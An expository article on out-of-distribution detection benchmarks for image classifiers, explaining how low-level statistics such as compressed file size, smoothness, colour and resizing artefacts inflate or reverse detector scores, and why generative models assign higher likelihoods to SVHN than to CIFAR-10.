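# Low-level image statistics as shortcuts in far out-of-distribution benchmarks

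## What a far out-of-distribution test measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign every input to one of their classes. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will put a photograph of a house number into one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average confidence of 91% when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise. In medicine or driving, a detector would ideally catch such an input and hand it to a person.

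Nobody can collect every unfamiliar image, so researchers use a second dataset and test whether the detector can tell it from the first. Many popular pairs of datasets differ in colour, texture and smoothness as well as subject matter, so a detector can do well or badly on them for reasons unrelated to what the images show.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most papers still follow Hendrycks and Gimpel's procedure. Researchers train a model on one dataset (the in-distribution data), holding back some of its images, and then mix the held-back images with images from another dataset. They compute an OOD score for each image in the mix, where a higher score means a less familiar image, and flag the images whose scores pass a threshold.

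Hendrycks and Gimpel's own score was very simple. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into class probabilities that add up to one. They took the largest of these probabilities and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar image.

Any single threshold trades missed OOD images against false alarms, which makes detectors awkward to compare. The usual way around this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area under it has a convenient reading as a probability:

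$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{in}})$$

Here $S_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a random OOD image and $S_{\text{in}}$ the score of a random in-distribution image, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

Suppose three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD images score 3, 4 and 6. The OOD images at 3 and 4 each score higher than two of the in-distribution images, and the one at 6 scores higher than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78.

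The other common metric is the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. With only three OOD images, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the detector has to flag every image with a score of 3 or higher. That includes the familiar image with score 5, so FPR95 is one third.

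Papers differ on which images they count as positives. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the familiar images, then counted the OOD images that it also accepted. In the toy example, the threshold would have to be above 5, so the OOD images with scores 3 and 4 would be accepted and the same six scores would give an FPR95 of two thirds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite covering some forty detection methods, count OOD images as positives and define the metric as the false positive rate at a 95% true negative rate, which, read literally, is 5% for every detector. This is presumably a wording error, but FPR95 figures from different papers need some care when compared.

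AUROC has no such problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that multiplying every score by −1 and also swapping which group counts as positive leaves it unchanged. Doing only one of the two turns it upside down. If a detector has AUROC $a$, then reversing its scores gives

$$P(-S_{\text{out}} > -S_{\text{in}}) = P(S_{\text{out}} < S_{\text{in}}) = 1 - a.$$

In the toy example, the reversed detector wins the two pairs that the original lost, for an AUROC of 2/9, or about 0.22.

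A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 has found nothing that separates the two datasets, whereas one with an AUROC of 0.1 separates them as well as a detector at 0.9 does, but in reverse order. The detector at 0.1 would still fail in use, because whoever deploys it must choose the direction of its score before the unfamiliar images arrive, and it would flag the familiar images first. Flipping the sign of the score after looking at the test set raises the AUROC for that pair of datasets but lowers it for any pair the detector had ordered correctly.

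AUROC also does not account for how rare OOD images are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. If one image in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD images and falsely flags 5% of familiar ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 images.

### The datasets, near and far

Six datasets come up again and again in this literature:

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.
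- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and kind, with 600 images in each of 100 other classes, such as flowers, fish, trees and household devices.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): over 600,000 small colour crops of digits from house numbers in Google Street View.
- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories, the same size as MNIST.
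- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for attributes such as hair colour.

Convenience probably explains some of the pairings. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have the same dimensions, as do MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, so a model built for one dataset in a pair can take images from the other without modification.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) introduced the terms "near" and "far" to the field in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They called the choice of outlier dataset a "subjective design choice" and proposed distinguishing near cases, where the inlier and outlier distributions are meaningfully similar, from far cases, where they are unrelated. In their medical examples, a patient with an unusual combination of pathologies is a near case and a completely broken sensor is a far case, with near cases more common in practice.

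They also offered a way to measure the distance, the confusion log probability (CLP). Pool both datasets and train several classifiers on all the classes together (Winkens and colleagues used five). Then show these classifiers new images from the OOD dataset and record how much probability they give, on average, to in-distribution classes:

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

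where $D$ is the set of OOD test images, $C_{\text{in}}$ the set of in-distribution classes, and $c_k(x)$ the classifiers' average probability that image $x$ belongs to class $k$. A value close to zero means that the classifiers often mix the two datasets up. Winkens and colleagues computed it for each OOD class separately and reported the range:

| Training dataset | OOD dataset | CLP, lowest to highest class | Their label |
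|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | near |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | near and far |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | far |

If the logarithm is natural, even the most confusable SVHN digit has only about a 1 in 2,000 probability of being mistaken for a CIFAR-10 object. The middle row is more mixed, because CIFAR-100 contains both leopards, which resemble the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and oranges, which resemble nothing in it. Most later authors call CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a near out-of-distribution pair.

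*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) also uses "near" and "far", but bases them on how close the classes are in meaning. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, it calls SVHN far and CIFAR-10 near. The best detectors at the time reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on the far pair and 0.85 on the near pair. The near pair is also hard for people. Fort and colleagues scored roughly 0.96 when they tried it themselves.

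There is no agreed measure for separating near from far out-of-distribution data. Liang and colleagues had already tried a statistical distance between the images themselves, and found that cropped images tended to be further from CIFAR-100 than shrunken images from the same sources, so the distance partly reflected how the images were prepared. CLP does not compare raw pixels, but it has a related weakness. Its classifiers can separate digits from dogs by texture or colour, so a very low value shows that two datasets are easy to tell apart, but not why.

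For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sort datasets by content, counting those of specific objects as near and those of digits, textures and scenery as far. They found this rule unworkable for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so there they sorted datasets by how hard each was to detect in their experiments. The finding that near images are harder to detect is therefore partly true by construction on ImageNet. Papers as recent as *RankOOD* (2025) still report near and far results in separate tables.

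### Likelihood as an OOD score

A generative model seems to offer a more direct sign of familiarity than a classifier's confidence, because it learns the distribution of the training images themselves. Given an image $x$, the model returns a density $p(x)$, and the log-likelihood is $\log p(x)$. Training maximizes the average log-likelihood of the training images. The idea of using density for detection goes back at least to Bishop in 1994. A low density at an input is taken to mean that the training data contained little like it, so the system makes no prediction. The OOD score is then the negative log-likelihood.

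Image papers usually convert this into bits per dimension,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. Lower means more likely. In the experiments of Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, one model averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images. That comes to about 10,600 bits for a whole image, against 24,576 bits for the raw pixel values at eight bits each. Dividing by $D$ makes large gaps look small. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits per image, which means that one density is about $10^{92}$ times the other.

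A density must also be added up over a region to give a probability, as Nalisnick and colleagues stress, so its value at a single image is not a probability. They trained their models on images with a little random noise added, which roughly imitates this adding up and brings the values closer to probabilities.

Four families of generative model matter here, and they arrive at $p(x)$ by different routes.

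An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value in an image from the ones before it. The exact likelihood of the image is the product of these predicted probabilities, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of hidden numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. Computing the exact likelihood would require summing over every possible setting of the hidden numbers, which takes too much computation, so training maximises a lower bound on it. Detectors built on VAEs use that bound or an estimate of the likelihood.

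A normalizing flow, such as the model Glow, is a reversible function $f$ that maps each image to a point $z = f(x)$ of the same dimension, where the points should follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The likelihood is again exact:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term measures how typical the mapped point is of the simple distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around the image. Many flows use coupling layers to keep $f$ reversible and the volume term quick to compute. These layers leave half of the values unchanged and use them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half.

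Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and teaching a network to reverse each step. The model generates new images by applying these reverse steps to pure noise. Computing its likelihood is less direct than for a flow. Adding up the errors of the denoising steps gives a bound on the likelihood, and solving a related differential equation gives an estimate.

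### Low-level statistics and shortcuts

All of these scores depend on pixels, which carry two kinds of information. Semantic content is what an image shows, such as a dog or a digit. Low-level statistics are properties that a program can compute without recognising any object, such as average colour, variance, texture, smoothness and compressed file size. The two datasets in a far pair usually differ in both. For example, SVHN images show digits and are also smoother than CIFAR-10 images. One would expect an AUROC of 0.99 on that pair from a detector that responds to the content, and equally from one that responds to the smoothness.

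A shortcut is a feature that gives the right answer on a benchmark without being the property its designers wanted to test. Whether smoothness is a shortcut therefore depends on what they wanted to test, and the founding papers differ on this. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed the problem as deciding whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data, so a change in smoothness is a valid cue. Zhang and colleagues define an OOD image as one whose label lies outside the known classes. Under their definition, a dog in an odd style (a case of covariate shift) is still a dog and ideally should not be flagged. Winkens and colleagues say that whether a change in lighting or camera position deserves a warning depends on the application. Most people interested in OOD detection, and nearly all who discuss detecting unknown objects, assume something like Zhang and colleagues' definition,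 which makes smoothness a shortcut.

Low-level image statistics can distort test results in opposite directions. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe a detector that uses no information about objects. It models the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, as a mixture of three Gaussian curves. Against shrunken images from LSUN, a dataset of rooms and other scenes, its average precision (a summary of how many alarms are correct as the threshold moves) was 99.7%, comparable with the best methods of the day. The high score came from pixel statistics, but a reader who saw only the number would wrongly credit the detector with recognising objects.

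The same detector fell to 58.0% on another version of LSUN. Salehi and colleagues trace the drop to the uniform colour and sparse texture of most images in that version. The pixel values of these images have about the same mean as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so the images fall in the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high. The detector therefore rates them as more familiar than many real CIFAR-10 images. If this effect is strong enough, the detector ranks the LSUN images as more familiar overall, and AUROC falls below 0.5.

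Whether a shortcut inflates a detector's score or reverses it can depend largely on how the datasets are paired. A detector that flags smooth images, regardless of its training data, would do well with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. If the two datasets were swapped, its AUROC would go from $a$ to $1 - a$, even though the detector and the images were the same. Inflated scores are harder to notice than reversals because a high AUROC gives nobody a reason to look further. The best-known reversal comes from Nalisnick and colleagues, whose generative models assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they had been trained on.

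## Telling the datasets apart by file size, colour and resizing

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, reproduced the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and SVHN without using a generative model. They got almost the same AUROC from the size of each image's PNG file. PNG compresses images losslessly by exploiting repetition and gradual change, without any training or information about what dogs or digits look like.

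Rules this simple are useful controls because they show how high a detector can score on a pair of datasets without recognising any objects.

### Compressed file size and smoothness

Serrà and colleagues brought every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, copying the single channel of greyscale images three times. They compressed each image at the strongest PNG setting, left out the file header, and divided the number of bits by the number of pixel values $D$:

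$$L(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{D}$$

where $|C(x)|$ is the length of the compressed image. Used alone as an OOD score, $L$ flags the images with the largest files. The table compares it with the negative log-likelihood from two models trained on CIFAR-10: the flow Glow, and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. All figures are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| OOD dataset | PNG size | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
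|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In about 92% of random pairs, the SVHN image has a smaller file than the CIFAR-10 image, and the two models rank the datasets almost the same way. Because file size and likelihood are also strongly correlated, Serrà and colleagues conclude that a complexity estimate would perform "as well (or bad)" as the likelihoods.

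File size agrees with the models' likelihoods on the very simple datasets and on noise, but not on traffic signs or faces. Traffic signs mostly compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet both models generally give them lower likelihoods, so the two scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5. File size therefore reproduces the models' worst failures, but the likelihood also carries some information that file size lacks.

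If SVHN is the in-distribution dataset instead, the same PNG file sizes would give an AUROC of 0.923. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.98 to 0.99 for generative models trained on SVHN, so file size alone would achieve most of their improvement over chance (0.5).

File size has the drawback that someone must decide in advance whether large or small files are suspicious. Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, a paper on novelty detection, avoided this with a score based on smoothness. They add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, a quantity called total variation, and measure how far the result lies from the average for the training images:

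$$TV(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad s(x) = \left|\,TV(x) - \overline{TV}_{\text{train}}\,\right|$$

Because the score uses an absolute value, it is high for both unusually smooth and unusually rough images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the score reaches an AUROC of 0.859 on SVHN without a neural network, but only 0.521 on CIFAR-100. File size also does no better than chance on that near pair, so CIFAR-100 is a harder test to pass using simple image statistics.

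### A Gaussian fitted to the pixels

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, tried one of the oldest density models in statistics. They treated each CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers and fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The model consists of the mean $\mu$ of each pixel value and the covariance $\Sigma$ of every pair of values, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Its log-density is

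$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \log\det\Sigma + D\log 2\pi\right].$$

The model has about 4.7 million parameters, nearly all of them covariances. It can represent that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, but it cannot represent a dog that might stand anywhere in the picture.

This Gaussian separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0, correctly assigning higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. The average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 for SVHN. When fitted to Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, the Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.865 with 308,000 parameters, while a flow with 44.4 million parameters performed at chance.

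Just and Ghosal also trained classifiers on labelled images from both datasets of a pair, which is an easier task than OOD detection. A flat boundary through pixel space completely separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST. The best flat boundary they found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN misclassified 18% of CIFAR-10 images and 15% of SVHN images. A network with only three hidden units did much better, correctly classifying 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of SVHN images. Its input was the first 30 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. These components mostly capture broad patches of light and dark, although a large digit in the middle of an image may also affect them.

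Not every simple density model matches the Gaussian's perfect score. Bergamin and colleagues fitted mixtures of 50 and 100 Gaussians to CIFAR-10, and the likelihood gave AUROCs of only 0.234 and 0.237 against SVHN. They also saw the reversal with probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a restricted Gaussian with a separate variance for each leading component and one shared variance for all remaining directions. They suspect that both models fit CIFAR-10 poorly. However, Just and Ghosal report an AUROC of 1.0 for PPCA on the same two datasets.

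The number of components probably explains much of the disagreement. Just and Ghosal kept 2,500 of them for CIFAR-10, whereas Bergamin and colleagues kept 50 or 100. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, where both groups tried 100 components, they agree almost exactly, at 0.958 and 0.956. To see why the number could matter, write the first term of the Gaussian's log-density as a sum over components:

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

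Here $a_i$ is how far the image lies from the mean along component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training images along it. When $\lambda_i$ is tiny, even a small deviation greatly lowers the likelihood. CIFAR-10 images hardly vary along many components, most of which are fine patterns from one pixel to the next. A full covariance matrix keeps each of these tiny variances, so SVHN images could be much less likely if they contain slightly more of some fine pattern than CIFAR-10 images do. With only 100 components, the other 2,972 directions share one variance, so small deviations in these patterns lower the likelihood much less, and smooth images get a high likelihood again.

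If this is right, the perfect AUROC depends on traces too faint for a person to notice, perhaps left by how each dataset's files were processed. It would have very little to do with the difference between digits and animals.

### Colour and brightness alone

An even simpler control would use only the average of each colour channel, or a colour histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each range of values and ignores their positions. There appears to be no published AUROC for such a detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The closest equivalent is the mixture of three Gaussian curves per channel that Salehi and colleagues describe, which gave a near-perfect result on shrunken LSUN images.

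In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) built thirteen test sets around chest CT and brain MRI scans and used them to test a histogram detector. The unfamiliar scans came from other scanners, patient groups or parts of the body, or contained artificial damage such as noise and motion. The detector brings all scans to the same spacing and brightness range, counts the brightness values in each scan, compresses the counts with principal component analysis and measures the distance to the training scans.

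At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar scans, the histogram detector also accepted 25% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The best of six deep-learning methods accepted 31%, and guessing would accept 95%. On several of the test sets, the histogram detector accepted no unfamiliar scans.

Vasiliuk and colleagues take this as a criticism of the deep methods, which missed an easy signal, and recommend the histogram as a baseline for future work. That is fair in their setting, because a hospital may well want a warning when a new scanner changes the brightness of its images. The change can spoil the model's output even though the anatomy is the same. The same result on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would be a criticism of the benchmark, at least for anyone who wants to test whether a method detects unknown objects.

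### How resizing leaves a trace

Most models accept only one image size, so researchers have to enlarge or shrink many test images. Enlarging an image adds pixels between the existing ones, usually by interpolation, which makes the image look blurred. For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 10, 50, 10, 50, inserting the average between each pair of neighbours gives 10, 30, 50, 30, 10, 30, 50. The difference between neighbouring pixels drops from 40 to 20, and the squared difference, which Tack and colleagues sum in their smoothness score, drops from 1,600 to 400.

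When a program shrinks an image, each new pixel replaces a block of old ones. If the program averages each block, points that were many pixels apart become neighbours and edges stay sharp. If it copies only one pixel from each block, a thin line survives in some places and vanishes in others, which leaves jagged edges and speckle.

A 32-pixel image enlarged to 64 pixels is usually blurrier than a 200-pixel image shrunk to 64, even if both show the same face. When the images in a pair of datasets have different original sizes, a detector can tell the datasets apart by sharpness alone.

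Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in two of the most popular OOD test sets, the resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet that researchers commonly pair with CIFAR-10. Their smoothness score reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the resized LSUN images and 0.905 on the ImageNet ones. When they made new versions with a standard resizing function, the AUROCs fell to 0.441 and 0.528. The new versions also contain a different selection of photographs, so resizing may not explain the whole drop, though it probably explains most of it.

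This fault is easy to see in enlarged pictures, but blur from mismatched sizes is less obvious because each dataset looks normal when viewed alone. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) encountered this blur while testing their detector, DiffPath, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*. DiffPath uses a diffusion model to turn each image step by step into pure noise, and records how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. It summarises each path in six numbers and flags images whose numbers are rare among the in-distribution training images. The diffusion model can be trained on a different dataset, in this case 64-pixel ImageNet images.

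Every test image therefore had to be 64 pixels wide. The obvious procedure enlarges CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, and shrinks CelebA images, which does not. To correct for this, Heng and colleagues first shrank the larger images to the original size of the smaller ones and then enlarged both sets together, so that both had the same blur. They report AUROCs with and without this correction:

| In-distribution | OOD | Resized unequally | Resized alike |
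|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures (photographs of surfaces) | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | Textures | 1.00 | 0.969 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.00 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Average of all twelve pairs | | 0.942 | 0.850 |

On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, a nearly perfect detector did about as well as chance after the correction. The overall average understates the effect, because five of the twelve pairs did not need the correction. Over the seven that did, the average AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.844. Before the correction, these seven results had also looked suspiciously similar, as if faces, surfaces and house numbers were all equally easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

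CIFAR-10 and CelebA still differ in other respects, despite the 0.502. DiffPath scored 0.897 on that pair when Heng and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 32-pixel CelebA images. But this model had been trained on faces, the images DiffPath was supposed to flag as unfamiliar, and few detectors in use could rely on having been trained on the kind of images they need to flag.

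The comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN was unaffected because both datasets come at 32 pixels. But DiffPath's score of 0.856 on that pair is almost identical to the 0.859 that Tack and colleagues got from smoothness alone. This could be a coincidence, but it means the score is little evidence that DiffPath detects content. Resizing all images the same way at test time also cannot undo any resizing done when a dataset was built. SVHN's creators cut digits of many sizes out of street photographs and resized them all to 32 pixels, so some of the dataset's smoothness may come from resizing.

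### One pair of datasets, three resizing methods

Even when everyone shrinks CelebA to 32 pixels, the choice of method matters. Published likelihood results for CIFAR-10 against CelebA had ranged from poor to good, and Bergamin and colleagues wondered whether preprocessing was partly responsible. They kept their trained models fixed and shrank the CelebA images in three ways. Bilinear interpolation gave the softest images. Lanczos, a more elaborate weighted average, gave sharper ones, and nearest-neighbour, which copies single pixels, gave the sharpest. The AUROCs for log-likelihood were:

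| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.531 | 0.750 | 0.932 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.703 | 0.828 | 0.927 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.564 | 0.756 | 0.896 |

Every column uses the same faces and the same models. With Glow, changing one setting in the image-loading code was enough to turn a detector close to chance into one that would count as strong in most papers. The figures resembled the poor results in the literature with bilinear resizing and the good ones with nearest-neighbour, although differences in the models and their training probably also contributed to the disagreement between published results.

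This experiment makes many published comparisons doubtful, because papers often copy the scores of older methods instead of running the methods again. Heng and colleagues, for example, list AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.995 for two older methods on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, next to their own scores. Unless all the papers shrank CelebA in the same way, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the methods.

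Some researchers have started to take precautions. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) cite the DiffPath result and shrink the larger images to match the smaller ones. Their detector uses a normalizing flow to map each image to noise, then tests whether that noise looks like a Gaussian sample. It reaches 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.671 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where plain log-likelihood gets 0.496. The CelebA pair is still hard for this recent method, although a few earlier methods scored above 0.99 on it. Shrinking the larger images avoids the blur that enlargement causes, but papers that do this still need to state the interpolation method so that others can compare results.

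### Naming the dataset an image came from

A neural network can tell apart even large collections of web photographs, which one might expect to be harder to distinguish than the small, specialised datasets in OOD benchmarks. In 2011, Torralba and Efros invented the game "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier guesses which of several datasets an image came from. Liu and He revived it in 2024 with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three huge collections designed to be varied. Their network chose the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

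Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point out in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that twenty human experts in Liu and He's study averaged 45.4% at telling the datasets apart, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. A network that small is unlikely to understand scenes better than the experts, so it was presumably using something they could not see or did not think to look for.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested which kinds of information let a network tell the datasets apart. For each kind, they removed all other information from the images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how often it identified the dataset correctly. They used a million training images from each dataset and a shorter training run than Liu and He. With this setup, a network trained on the original images reached 82.0% accuracy.

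| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies, in grey) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies, in grey) | 70.4% |
| Map of object types, without texture | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

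A classifier given only the average colour of each image beats chance by 15 percentage points, mainly because YFCC images are darker than the others. Giving it all the pixels in random order, which keeps the full range of colours but destroys all texture, adds only a few points. A classifier given only fine detail is nearly as accurate as one given the original images. The arrangement of the scene seems to matter little, since accuracy stayed close to 82% when Zeng and colleagues cut the images into 16-pixel squares and shuffled them.

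The content of the images differs too. Blur and compression can hardly affect a caption, yet identifying the dataset from captions still gave 63.8% accuracy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that differences in content are a major reason networks can identify the dataset. They also report that passing every image through a variational autoencoder, which should remove many traces of compression and resizing, lowered accuracy only to 77.4%.

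Saleknia and Sabokrou disagree. They found that the collections have distinct distributions of original image size, and argue that resizing all the images to a common size leaves a different interpolation pattern in each collection. Networks could identify the source accurately even for computer-generated images with no meaningful content. To measure content separately, they clustered the images without dataset labels, using features from DINOv2, a vision model trained to give similar outputs for different crops and colourings of an image. The clusters matched the datasets at close to chance.

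The experiment with computer-generated images shows that resizing traces are enough to tell collections apart. The clustering result is weaker evidence that their content is the same, because a clustering algorithm looks for the largest divisions among the images, such as between people and landscapes. Two collections could contain these in clearly different proportions and still be spread across every cluster. The caption results are hard to explain unless the collections differ in content. Both kinds of difference are probably real, but the percentages in the table don't show their relative size, because the same image can be identifiable in several ways at once.

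The game shows that many cues distinguish even collections of similar photographs, but not which of those cues a particular OOD detector uses. The networks in the game train on labelled images from every dataset, so they can learn whatever differences separate them. An OOD detector usually trains on only one dataset and may miss a difference that a labelled classifier would easily find.

The same limit applies to file size, smoothness and the Gaussian. Their scores on SVHN show that it can be separated from CIFAR-10 without using content, but a given detector might use content anyway. Finding out requires changing a low-level statistic without changing the content, then checking whether the detector's score changes. The resizing experiments did this for CelebA, and the scores changed a great deal.

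## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, looked for a way to tell when the output of a neural network that monitored oil flow through pipelines was unreliable. The concern was inputs unlike anything in the training data. Bishop's method flagged an input only when its density fell below a threshold, so a high density never raised an alarm. According to *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020), Bishop's test used examples that were each a list of 16 numbers, and a model of four classes of data successfully picked out examples of a fifth.

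Researchers later applied the same expectation to images. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review article, still gives it as the starting point for this kind of detector, but warns that normalizing flows can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones.

### The experiment with Glow

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the expectation with a version of Glow small enough to fit on one GPU. It was only about 0.1 bits per dimension worse than the full-size original on CIFAR-10 test images. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and tested it on unfamiliar images from SVHN, then trained another on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST. They also tried images of a single shade and images of random pixels. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

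| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One flat shade (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar dataset a higher likelihood than their own training images. For a CIFAR-sized image with 3,072 pixel values, the gap between new CIFAR-10 images and SVHN images is

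$$(3.464 - 2.389) \times 3{,}072 \approx 3{,}300 \text{ bits},$$

which makes the density of a typical SVHN image about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Overfitting can't account for this. The model does prefer the CIFAR-10 images it trained on to new ones, but only by about 240 bits.

The flat grey image has the highest likelihood of anything in the CIFAR-10 column. The model encodes it in about 1,800 bits, compared with 10,600 for a photograph. A broken camera might produce a similar blank frame, and a detector with Bishop's one-sided threshold would accept it as familiar. Random pixels take 15.8 bits per value, nearly twice the 8 bits needed to store each value without a model, so the detector would easily flag them as unfamiliar.

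### Ruling out a fault in the model

A few strange images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of all the images. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted higher than CIFAR-10's. They then looked for a possible cause in Glow or its training.

The reversal also appeared in RealNVP (an earlier flow), PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which compute likelihoods in quite different ways. It appeared with other training data too. Glow trained on CelebA's faces rated SVHN images as more likely than the faces, and Glow trained on ImageNet rated SVHN as much more likely than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as modestly more likely. Choi and Jang independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal in Glow in the same year.

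Stopping training earlier would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models, each with a different random starting point, did not help either, and the plot looked nearly identical to that of a single model. In classifiers, such ensembles often reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because the members' predictions tend to differ on them.

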